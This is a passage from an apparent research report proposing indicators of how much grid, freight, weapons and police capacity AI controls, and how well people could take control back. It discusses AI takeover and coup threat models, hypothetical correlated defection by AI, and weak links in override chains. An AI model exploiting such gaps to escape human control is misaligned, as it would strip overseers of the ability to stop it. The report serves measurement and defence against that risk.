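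In a March 2026 webinar, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body that works with utilities, demonstrated an alarm assistant that lets control-room staff ask questions in plain English, such as which alarms involve voltage. Its latest additions include "basic suggested actions" (EPRI, 2026). The assistant is still advisory, but a yearly indicator should record this kind of move from explaining alarms to suggesting responses.

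EPRI's planning assistant, Raphson, works more independently. An engineer sets an objective, and Raphson writes a scope of work for the engineer to approve. It then creates AI agents that run simulations, fix basic problems in the models and write reports. One agent specialises in protection relays, and its listed tasks include checking how relays work together and updating their settings.

Raphson works on studies rather than the live grid, so an engineer would presumably have to load any new settings into real relays. But those relays then act in a fraction of a second, without human approval. If the engineer missed a harmful setting, an advisory tool would have determined what an automatic device did months later. The share of megawatts in each mode would not show this, so utilities would also have to record which safety settings AI drafted and how thoroughly engineers checked them.

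In *Market Insight*, a study for the research firm Verdantix, Aguirre and Skinner find that utilities are quickly adopting AI for forecasting, planning and monitoring equipment, but that its use in real-time autonomous control remains limited. They attribute this limited use to security, regulatory and operational risks, and they expect the pressure to use more AI to grow as the grid becomes more complex. Their summary gives no percentages, so "limited" could mean 1% of capacity or 10%.

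Most of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own projects, and it focuses on high-voltage control rooms, so it may miss changes elsewhere. For example, Santee Cooper plans to use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", but declined to tell Utility Dive which processes, so they could be office tasks such as invoicing or work much closer to running a power station.

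### Batteries and flexible demand

Closed-loop AI is probably most common in batteries and in virtual power plants, which use software to run many small devices, such as home batteries and car chargers, as one power station. Both suit automatic control because they respond quickly and earn money from small changes in price. No human trader could choose the best moment to charge each of 100,000 home batteries. Utility Dive reports that utilities already use deep learning to manage such devices and to run demand response (paying customers to use less power at busy times).

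Owners of large batteries often use bidding software to sell their power. Tesla's Autobidder, for instance, forecasts prices and chooses when to offer a battery's electricity to the market. The grid operator's dispatch program then accepts or rejects the offer. The owner may set limits, such as a minimum charge, but nobody approves each bid. If the software learned to forecast from data, the battery is at least partly AI-controlled even under the narrow definition.

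State officials counted about 15,700 MW of batteries in California in 2025, and the highest demand ever recorded on the state's main grid was about 52,000 MW. If AI ran every battery, it could control the equivalent of around 30% of record demand until the batteries ran out. The real share is lower, and calculating it requires knowing which batteries use learned software and which follow simple timetables or human traders.

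Virtual power plants are smaller, but they can coordinate many devices at once. In a test in July 2025, more than 100,000 Californian home batteries together supplied an average of 535 MW for two hours, according to the consultancy Brattle. That is as much as a medium-sized power station. People scheduled the test but software carried it out, so an indicator should record who chooses the event as well as who controls the devices during it.

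Data centres are a newer source of flexible demand. Emerald AI makes software that slows computing jobs or adjusts cooling and backup power when a utility asks a data centre to use less electricity. The company told Utility Dive that utilities "retain full dispatch authority" and that both sides agree in advance on limits, such as how often requests can come and how long they can last. The utility therefore decides when demand should fall and by how much, but the software decides how to reduce it, so recording the arrangement only as human-run would leave out the software's decision.

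Data centres could vary their power use by many gigawatts. Utility Dive reports that Goldman Sachs expects US data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. It also reports modelling by Boston University researchers, which found that AI computing could vary its power use by 18% to 55% of its average. If that range applied to all 66 gigawatts, it would be about 12 to 36 gigawatts. This is an upper limit, since many data centres do other kinds of computing and most haven't agreed to vary their power use.

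### New York's inventory

New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, has begun to collect some of the missing information. On 17 September 2026, it launched an inquiry into how electricity, gas and water companies use AI. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the regulators worry AI is creating new risks for critical infrastructure. The commission's order requires utilities to file "a complete inventory" of the ways they use AI in their operations, along with their policies, procedures and protocols for it. The commission will then compare those rules with common standards for managing AI.

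The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model each system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. This would help separate single-purpose programs from general-purpose models. The first filings were due within 60 days, by about 16 November. No results seem to have become public by early December.

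The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people set. Read literally, this is broad enough to include automatic generation control, which makes decisions that affect the physical grid in order to keep its frequency steady, an objective people set. One utility might therefore list every automatic system it owns, while another lists only its chatbots and machine-learning tools.

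Automated grid equipment could cause this kind of disagreement. *NYSEG, RG&E tout grid upgrades as customers brace for new rate increases* (2026) reports that two utilities in upstate New York announced in May 2026 that they had expanded their use of automated grid technology, smart meters and remote monitoring. A switch that reroutes power around a fault by following a fixed program would probably meet the commission's definition, but many engineers wouldn't call it AI. Unless the commission gives further guidance, a difference between two companies' inventories may reflect how they read the order rather than how much AI they use.

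New York regulators wrote that the true extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear", though they had some examples. Utilities in the state use AI to predict power cuts and electricity use. National Grid has used a system called GridCARE to find room on the network for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority has used AI to check drone data for vegetation problems. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting faulty equipment.

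None of these examples involves AI directing electricity in real time, which fits the evidence from EPRI and Verdantix. But a few examples are weak evidence about systems the companies didn't mention, which is a good reason to require an inventory.

The number of entries on that inventory would be a poor indicator by itself. A company with 40 chatbots and one AI system running all its batteries would report 41 uses. If it scrapped 20 of the chatbots and gave the AI control of its power stations as well, the total would fall to 21 or 22 while AI's physical capacity rose. Four further questions would make the filings much more useful:

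- How many megawatts can the system change, or how much load can its switches disconnect?
- For how many hours a year does it operate in each of the three modes?
- When it gives advice, how often do staff reject or change it?
- Can it send commands directly to equipment, or only to a person or another program?

As a first step, regulators could ask utilities to sort their entries using the order's wording, which would not require a new form. Systems that make only predictions or recommendations are advisory at most, while those that make decisions could be supervised or closed-loop.

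Connecticut may ask for more detail. In October 2026, its attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review, covering power plants, the grid, water treatment, forecasting and customer service. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* reports that they want utilities to disclose each system's objectives and level of human oversight. If the regulator agrees and requires common categories for oversight, Connecticut's data would come closer to measuring control than New York's.

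### What EU registers will cover

The EU's AI Act requires companies to register only certain risky systems. It treats AI as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers must enter most other kinds of high-risk AI in an EU-wide database, but these infrastructure systems go on national registers. Anyone who wanted a European total would have to combine those registers.

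These registers could miss the systems that matter most. The Act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect equipment or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An AI that dispatched a country's power stations would be needed for the grid to function, so under this description it might not have to be registered. The main text's wider test includes any component whose failure would endanger health or safety, and a dispatch system might well meet it. Regulators or courts may have to decide which reading applies.

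The Act also excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote, so its definition of AI is narrower than New York's. An ordinary automatic relay could appear in New York's inventory but not on a European register. Registration also doesn't require the maker to state how many megawatts a system controls, and one registered product could run at a single substation or at hundreds.

The duty to register was originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this group of high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. American state inquiries therefore look like the better source for the next year or so.

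### Warehouses and ports

The same three modes apply to freight, but the units are items, containers and miles instead of megawatts. Freight passes through several stages, and AI may run one of them completely while people do the rest.

Warehouse robots are the largest group. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its robots worked at more than 300 sites. It also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes, and expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. This is closed-loop operation because nobody approves each turn a robot makes. The IFR's sales figures may not include these robots, since Amazon builds many of them itself.

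Amazon has a million robots, but this doesn't mean that AI runs its warehouses. Suppose each item goes through five steps: unloading, storage, transport across the building, picking and packing. If robots handle only the transport, a company could truthfully say that robots help with 100% of its orders, although AI runs only one of the five steps and nothing would leave the building if people stopped picking. A better measure would be the share of items that go through each step without human handling or approval, but warehouse companies don't seem to publish this regularly.

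The software that directs the robots needs its own entry. A cart that follows instructions has little autonomy, but a central AI that directs thousands of carts controls the flow of goods through the whole building. Grading each cart separately would miss this, so it would be more accurate to record how many items per hour pass through the central system and whether staff can see and stop its instructions in time.

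Ports have better data, though mostly about buildings and equipment. The 2025 inventory of automated container terminals covers 9.0% of the world's main terminals. Excluding those that automate only vertical movements in their stacking yards would lower the share to about 3%. Both figures measure what share of terminals have certain equipment, not what share of the world's containers AI moves.

Most automated stacking cranes seem closest to supervised operation, but an operator with around 25 of them can't follow every lift. If the operator looks at a crane only when it sends a request for help, routine lifts are closed-loop and difficult ones are human-run. Terminals already record these requests, so they could publish the share of lifts completed without one. They would also need to report how many cranes follow fixed rules, because lifts by those cranes wouldn't count under the narrow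 definition.

### Driverless trucks and mine haulage

Driverless trucks are closer to closed-loop operation, with remote staff available for advice. Aurora began commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Soon afterwards it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though it maintained that this observer would not drive. If the observer could brake in an emergency, the truck was supervised, even if the software drove exactly as before. A record of who is in the cab is therefore not enough to determine whether a truck is supervised.

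Aurora reported more than 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025. Tractor-trailers and similar trucks drive about 195 billion miles a year in the United States, or nearly 100 billion in six months, so Aurora's share was roughly one mile in a million. That figure is more than a year old and covers only one company, so the current driverless share could be many times higher. But even a thousand driverless trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, would account for only about 0.1% of the national total.

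Even if their national share were only 0.1%, driverless trucks could carry half the fuel or food between two cities, which would be a serious local dependence. Reports of driverless miles should therefore include the routes and types of cargo, especially where few human drivers remain.

Mines have used driverless haul trucks for much longer. Komatsu began running them commercially at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, before modern machine learning became common in vehicles. The early trucks followed programmed routes on private roads by satellite positioning, with staff in a control room. They would count as AI under a broad definition, but probably not under a narrow one. Newer trucks may use learned systems to recognise obstacles while an older program still chooses the route.

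Caterpillar reported about 690 autonomous haul trucks at the end of 2024, with a target of more than 2,000 by 2030. Komatsu and several Chinese companies have their own fleets, so this isn't a world total. No regular public series seems to track the share of the world's ore that autonomous trucks carry. A count of trucks would be a poor substitute, because the largest trucks can carry several times as much as smaller ones, and autonomous trucks can work through shift changes.

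Mining companies could probably calculate the better figure, the share of tonnes hauled by driverless trucks, easily, since they weigh or estimate each load and know which truck carried it. They would only need to total the tonnes separately for driverless and human-driven trucks. At a mine where driverless trucks do all the hauling, the share for hauling could be close to 100%, even if people still operate the diggers that fill the trucks.

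## Counting autonomous weapons

Armies don't publish how many of their weapons AI directs, and governments and humanitarian organisations disagree on which weapons to count. Depending on the definition, the total for one army can range from a few dozen to more than a million.

### One drone under two definitions

A small attack drone's autonomy depends on whether a person or software finds the target, selects it and approves the attack.

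The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition but puts more weight on what the user knows. It calls a weapon autonomous if the weapon attacks when sensor data match a general target profile, such as the shape of a tank, so that the user doesn't choose or even know the specific target.

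| How the drone attacks | Who finds the target | Who selects it | Who approves the attack | US directive | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers it into a truck by video | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| A pilot picks a truck and software steers the last few hundred metres | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Software finds a truck and asks a person for permission | Software | Person, from the software's suggestions | Person | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
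| Software finds and attacks a truck while a person watches and could intervene | Software | Software | Nobody | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Software finds and attacks a truck with nobody watching | Software | Software | Nobody | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| People send it to a particular petrol station, where software picks the object to hit | People find the site, software the object | Software | People, but only for the site | Arguable | Probably autonomous |

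The petrol station is the hardest case to classify. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This includes some missiles that find their target after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the intended targets will be in view. A lawyer could argue that a petrol station and its fuel tanks are such a group. But the weapon would still count as autonomous under the Red Cross test, because nobody chose the particular fuel tank it hit.

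The two definitions also differ on landmines. The Red Cross considers them rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim's weight or movement sets them off, while the US directive excludes them.

Suppose an army has 10,000 attack drones. Pilots steer 9,000 of them all the way, 900 have software for the final approach, 60 need permission to attack, and 40 choose their own targets. The army also has 100 air defence guns with an automatic mode and a million landmines in storage. The army could truthfully report 40 autonomous drones, 140 autonomous weapons, 1,000 drones with AI, or 1,000,140 autonomous weapons including mines.

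Neither definition requires AI. Since around 1980, navies have had guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a crew might have only seconds to react. These guns follow rules that engineers wrote, so they count as autonomous weapons but not as AI under the narrow definition used for power grids. An indicator for the takeover argument should list them separately because, unlike drones, they are fixed to a ship and can't go looking for people.

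In August 2025, Ukraine began using small, human-piloted interceptor drones against Russian attack drones. By June 2026, AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026). These interceptors are mobile and learn from data, so they are more relevant to the takeover argument than an old naval gun is.

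### Attempts at a count

The best-known attempt to count autonomous weapons is *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2017. Its dataset covered 381 systems, but many of these used autonomy only for tasks such as navigation. SIPRI found that the weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were mostly defensive and worked under human supervision. The only offensive ones it knew of were loitering munitions, which circle an area until they detect a target.

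The dataset is now a historical baseline, since it predates the mass use of small drones in Ukraine. It also counts types of system, not individual weapons, so the total would still be 381 if an army bought 100,000 copies of one drone on the list.

SIPRI's Yearbook summary (2026) gives no newer total. It lists autonomous weapons among technologies "now being routinely used in armed conflicts", along with AI-assisted targeting, precision weapons, drone swarms and cyber operations. The statement shows that SIPRI no longer considers such weapons exceptional, but it is consistent with anywhere from ten attacks a month to ten thousand. By contrast, the same summary estimates that nine countries have 12,187 nuclear warheads, and divides them into deployed, stored and retired.

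Deliveries of guidance equipment give more concrete numbers. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. The kits provide terminal guidance, steering a drone during the last part of its flight. A pilot marks an object on the video, and software tracks it and keeps the drone pointed at it. This helps because jamming or hills often cut the radio link just before impact.

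Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so 33,000 kits would equip about 0.7% of them. The real share was probably higher, because other companies make similar equipment. But if a person always picks the target, none of these drones is autonomous under either definition.

Delivery counts also overstate how many weapons an army has at any one time, because most attack drones fly only once. If 33,000 kits arrived evenly over six months and each waited a month before use, the army would hold about 5,500 at a time. The robot federation's assumption that machines last twelve years does not fit these drones.

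Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology group, have since tested more of this equipment, trying terminal guidance on moving ground targets in order to buy the best systems quickly (Центр журналистских расследований, *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением*, 2026). Six of the seven manufacturers passed, according to Шподарева's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026). That headline means "AI drones find and destroy targets themselves", but the article is about drones that steer themselves towards a target in the final stage. A researcher who compiled a dataset from headlines would put these drones in the wrong category.

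Other drones fall in between. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that find, follow and destroy targets, although soldiers say people still decide whether to attack. If so, the drones are semi-autonomous under the US directive. They may differ from autonomous weapons only by a software setting, so it would make sense to count them as a leading indicator.

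A widely repeated claim is that drones carry out more than 95% of Ukraine's strikes. This measures how much Ukraine relies on drones compared with artillery and other weapons, not how much the drones decide for themselves. The figure could reach 100% with a human piloting every drone. Suppose drones carry out 950 of every 1,000 strikes. If pilots steer 900 of those drones to impact, software steers 45 through the final approach, and five choose their own targets, then 0.5% of all strikes are autonomous.

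### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a weapon that may have chosen its own target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone called a Molniya headed for a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported the case seven weeks later in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

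Ukrainian specialists already suspected that Russia was testing something new. ZN.ua's *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* reports that before the strike, the drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, had published a photograph of a Molniya with no control antenna. On 3 July, he said that Russia was using an autonomous version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Ukrainian officials later told The New York Times that Russia had been testing such drones there since May. Neither account gives a number, though "mass" use suggests far more drones than "testing".

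Military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of the fatal drone and of others that struck the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence item by item, and most items have more than one possible explanation.

| What they found | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and the group of about six flying that day sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them or approving targets during the flight | They could have been flying to fixed coordinates |
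| They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars | They had enough computing power to recognise objects | The same module can handle navigation or terminal guidance |
| A module held images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by camera without satellite signals | People could still have chosen the exact target in advance |
| The code showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack | The drone could select a target itself | The fatal drone may not have run the same code |

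The investigators inferred from this evidence that people had programmed the drone to fly to a specific petrol station, where its software would look for a target such as a propane tank. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* adds that air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because of the missing antennas and the Nvidia modules, and that the later investigation supported their suspicion. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) reports that, unlike this drone, earlier AI drones needed an operator to confirm the target and used AI only for the last few hundred yards.

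The code is the most important evidence, since the other findings would also fit a drone that simply flew to a point on a map. But the code probably didn't come from the drone that killed the three people. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Ukraine took the data from drones that had failed to explode, and the fatal one did explode. Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage doesn't appear in the Times article, although reporters photographed the modules in two other drones. The conclusion about the fatal drone therefore depends partly on its similarity to the others.

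Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). This independently confirms the hardware but not what the software did. The rest of the technical evidence comes from one side in the war, and nobody outside the investigation seems to have published an analysis of the code.

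The drone's target when it crashed is also uncertain. It failed to get around a building near the station, so the impact doesn't show which object it had selected, or whether it had selected one yet. The idea that it was aiming at the propane tanks is an inference from its training.

The drone probably had no human pilot, and it is fairly likely that its software would have made the final choice of target. Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that experts believe it was the first. There may have been earlier cases that left no usable wreckage.

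One public database already describes the strike misleadingly. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". The fuller accounts agree that people chose the station and that the drone missed it. A count based on such entries could misclassify the strike without anyone noticing, because the entry leaves out the detail on which the two definitions might disagree.

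### The attack on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026, Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones in a daytime attack. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported ten deaths in Kyiv in its headline, while President Zelensky gave eight that evening. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the drones used an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but presents no wreckage showing that these drones did so.

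"Autonomous guidance" could mean only that a drone navigates without satellites. Identifying a drone's model isn't enough to establish autonomy either, because jet-powered drones over Kyiv can have human pilots. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a strike on a business centre by a Geran-5, a jet-powered model, in which a second drone circled nearly three kilometres above the site and relayed video and commands between the Geran-5 and its operator. Russian forces released the footage on 29 September.

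Some evidence suggests that target-finding AI is spreading. Скуратов (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarises a Financial Times report that Russia increasingly uses it in attacks on Kyiv to get around jamming. Beskrestnov, who now advises Zelensky on military technology, said that the standard program makes a jammed drone keep searching for its target while it has fuel, and that another program makes it strike anywhere. He also said that jamming can't bring down or redirect these drones, according to Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*.

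If Beskrestnov is right, one drone can move between categories mid-flight. It might head for a target that people chose, lose its way because of jamming, and then pick a building by itself. Ukraine's jammers could therefore increase the number of autonomous attacks without any change in Russia's weapons. A good count would record both what a drone can do and what it was doing when it struck. On the public evidence, the number of drones that chose their own targets on 2 December could be anything from none to all 35.

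### How far wreckage can serve as a measurement

Wreckage is still the best public evidence about weapons whose owners won't describe them. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes a visit to a Ukrainian defence ministry institution where specialists take captured drones apart. They document each drone, map its internal systems, trace the parts to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. At the time of the visit, they had recently found a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, probably so that a drone can navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. They didn't yet know whether Russia would use it widely.

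Hardware can at least show what a drone can't do. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) reports that a credit-card-sized computer such as a Raspberry Pi 4 is enough for camera navigation, and that similar boards can handle terminal guidance. A Jetson Orin can also detect and classify possible targets. A drone with only the weaker board is therefore less likely to choose its own targets. But Molfar notes that going from human approval to full autonomy requires no new hardware. Two drones with identical modules could fall into different categories because one has an antenna and needs human approval.

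Ukraine's military intelligence agency has also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Counting the modules would probably give a reasonable upper estimate of how many recovered weapons could select targets, as long as Russia doesn't switch to another computer.

Wreckage is also a biased sample, because drones that fail to explode leave much more evidence than drones that work. Suppose investigators examine 50 intact drones and find target-selection code in ten, or 20%. If autonomous drones are twice as likely as others to survive intact, perhaps because their new software often makes them miss, they make up only about 11% of launches. Even without that bias, a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

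The researchers Laichter met estimated that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can change its drones again after two or three. Statistics from the same laboratories could therefore be out of date within two or three months. Encryption could also limit what the laboratories learn. The module examined by the Zaporizhzhia investigators was unencrypted, which helped them. If Russia encrypts the next ones, specialists may find the same computer but learn much less about what it was doing.

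Ukraine could make its findings more useful by publishing monthly totals of how many drones specialists examined, how many had antennas, how many had computers capable of recognising objects, and how many held code for selecting targets. These totals would show a trend without revealing how to defeat any particular drone. They would not cover weapons in storage or those belonging to countries at peace.

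### What the Pentagon must report

A US reporting requirement could fill part of this gap. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the congressional defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The report must list the systems that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver from review, and those still under review. The previous year's act requires the Defense Department to notify the committees when it changes Directive 3000.09.

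None of the annual reports appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many systems the lists contain. Publishing the reports would help, but the lists would still be incomplete. Under the directive, senior officials don't have to review supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against fast or massed attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with terminal guidance, are also exempt. The lists therefore probably leave out both the oldest autonomous weapons and the drones that a software change could most easily make autonomous.

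The act requires a list of system types, like SIPRI's, but not the number of weapons. Congress could ask for the number in service, whether they may attack people or only equipment, and whether an operator must approve each attack. Military secrecy limits what the Pentagon could publish, but a national total would reveal much less than a list of models. The US government has released the total size of its nuclear stockpile several times.

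### How many people a unit of force still needs

Another possible measure of coercive capacity is the number of people who must cooperate to deliver a given amount of force. This measure avoids some arguments about definitions and is closer to what worries people who study coups.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone trying to seize a state has so far needed help from many people, including soldiers, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup. If machines do the soldiers' work and obey whoever controls them, that check disappears. A hostile AI could then also act without having to deceive or persuade soldiers.

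The number of people needed can fall sharply even if no weapon becomes autonomous. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of small drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Suppose a crew of four can launch ten drones a day, and an army wants 100 hits a day. The last column of the table assumes that each person has an independent 5% chance of refusing.

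| Type of drone | Share that hit | Flights needed | People needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to impact | 15% | 667 | 267 | About one in a million |
| Pilot picks the target, software finishes the approach | 75% | 133 | 53 | About 7% |
| Software picks the target, and each crew launches 100 a day | 75% | 133 | 5 | About 77% |

Terminal guidance alone cuts the number of people needed by 80%, although neither definition would count any of the weapons as autonomous. The chances of refusal are only illustrative. Real soldiers influence one another, and a commander can often replace a few who refuse. But the basic point holds, since a small group is easier to select for loyalty than a large one.

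Deciding whom to count is harder than it looks in the table. In 2011, the US Air Force said that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, although only a small crew flew it. Mechanics who refuse to work can keep a drone from flying tomorrow, but they probably can't stop one that is already in the air. The count therefore needs a stated period, like the figure for recoverable capacity in the formula. For a coup that lasts two days, it should include only the people whose refusal would reduce the force within that time.

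People who approve attacks also differ in how able they are to refuse. Molfar describes research by SIPRI's Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun on systems in which AI suggests targets and a person makes the final decision. As the AI works faster, the person sees more suggestions and has less time to check each one, and in the extreme case just presses a button. Planting bad suggestions, as in the test proposed for other overseers, would give some idea of how many of these people still make decisions.

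Having few people who can refuse orders may have some advantages. Soldiers sometimes carry out atrocities or start coups themselves, and a machine could in principle refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened recruit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI designed to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. That would replace the human check with one that works only if the AI is trustworthy, and the takeover argument is that it may not be. For this purpose, the safer indicator counts only the people who can refuse, not machines designed to refuse.

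### Police and border robots

Police forces matter because anyone attempting a coup or takeover would have to control civilians as well as defeat armies. No one regularly counts police robots nationally or worldwide, but some local data are good. California requires its police agencies to publish yearly reports on their military equipment, including how many remotely piloted aircraft and ground vehicles they own and how they used them. Most of these machines carry cameras and have human operators, so the reports mainly provide a baseline for detecting later changes. The reports would be more useful if agencies also recorded whether each machine carries a weapon and whether software can direct it without an operator. Armed versions may be coming. Tu.no reports that the Oslo police have developed a drone with an electroshock weapon, which is still being tested.

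The defence company Anduril announced in September 2024 that it had deployed its 300th autonomous surveillance tower and that the towers covered about 30% of the southern US border. They detect and follow people and vehicles and alert border agents. They are AI-controlled in the sense that nobody directs each camera, but they can't stop anyone. One agent may be able to watch many more miles than before, while an arrest still takes about as many agents. Border agencies should therefore publish separate staffing figures for surveillance, pursuit and arrest, because a single average could show a large fall in staff per mile even if every use of force still depended on an agent's cooperation.

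## Measuring whether people could take control back

R(t) in the formula is meant to measure override capacity, which is people's ability to stop AI-controlled machines and keep the work going. It is the hardest part of the formula to find data for. Most organisations can list their machines, but few publish what happened when they last tried to run without them.

### Five links that must all hold

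Suppose an AI runs a city's water pumps and one night begins to let the pressure fall. People take back control only if all of the following happen:

1. Someone notices in time.
2. Someone with the authority to switch the AI off decides to do it.
3. The command reaches the pumps.
4. The pumps obey.
5. The water keeps flowing without the AI, because staff run the pumps by hand or with simpler equipment. This is manual fallback.

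If each of the five links works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The city would then lose control of its pumps or run out of water in about four out of ten emergencies, even though five separate reports of 90% might satisfy a regulator. Improving one link to 99% would raise the total only to 65%. The chain can't be more reliable than its weakest link, so if manual fallback works 20% of the time, the chain works at most 20% of the time, however good the alarms and stop buttons are.

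Links that share causes of failure aren't independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than 59%. If all five fail together in one emergency out of ten, the chain works 90% of the time. If no two ever fail together, each breaks the chain in a different tenth of emergencies, and the chain works 50% of the time. A company could move closer to 50% by cutting staff wherever it installs better remote controls. Its modern sites would then lack operators and its well-staffed sites would have old equipment, so nearly every site would have one weak link.

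The chain can also work in most emergencies but fail in nearly all of the worst ones. Suppose nine emergencies in ten are ordinary faults, in which each link works 95% of the time. The tenth is an attack that also disrupts phones and control screens, so each link works only 45% of the time. Each link averages 90%, and the chain works in about 70% of all emergencies, but it works in only about 2% of attacks. A correlated defection would probably resemble the attack more than the ordinary fault, so success rates from ordinary faults could greatly overstate people's chances of taking control back.

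The delays at each step add up. If staff take 10 minutes to notice the falling pressure, 20 to reach a manager, 1 to send the command, 5 to stop the pumps safely and 3 hours to get operators to every site, the city needs 3 hours and 36 minutes of stored water. With only two hours' worth, the taps would run dry even if every step worked.

### What research on control adds

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the debate about losing control of AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to keep setting and changing goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal.

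The loop corresponds fairly closely to the first four links. The capacity requirement explains why a working stop button isn't enough, since three port operators who can quickly stop 32 cranes still can't drive them all. Chin and colleagues also note that people can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone can keep them from getting what they need. By this definition, a city that has switched off a hostile AI but has no water has still lost control of its water supply.

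The five links do not include the ability to change an AI's goals. If staff stop an AI and later restart it unchanged, they have only interrupted the problem. Override records should therefore include how long a verified fix took and whether the problem came back.

Engineers in safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such gaps. It treats safety as a control problem, in which a system becomes unsafe when nothing keeps it within its limits. This can happen even if every component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back.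 Next they ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally look for the causes.

In STPA, a command can be unsafe if nobody gives it, if it causes harm, if it comes at the wrong time or if it lasts for the wrong length of time. A stop command can go wrong in all of these ways. Staff might never send it, or it might halt a car on a railway crossing. It might arrive after a pump has burst a pipe, or staff might lift it before they find the fault. A count of successful stops should therefore include only those that left the machines in a safe state.

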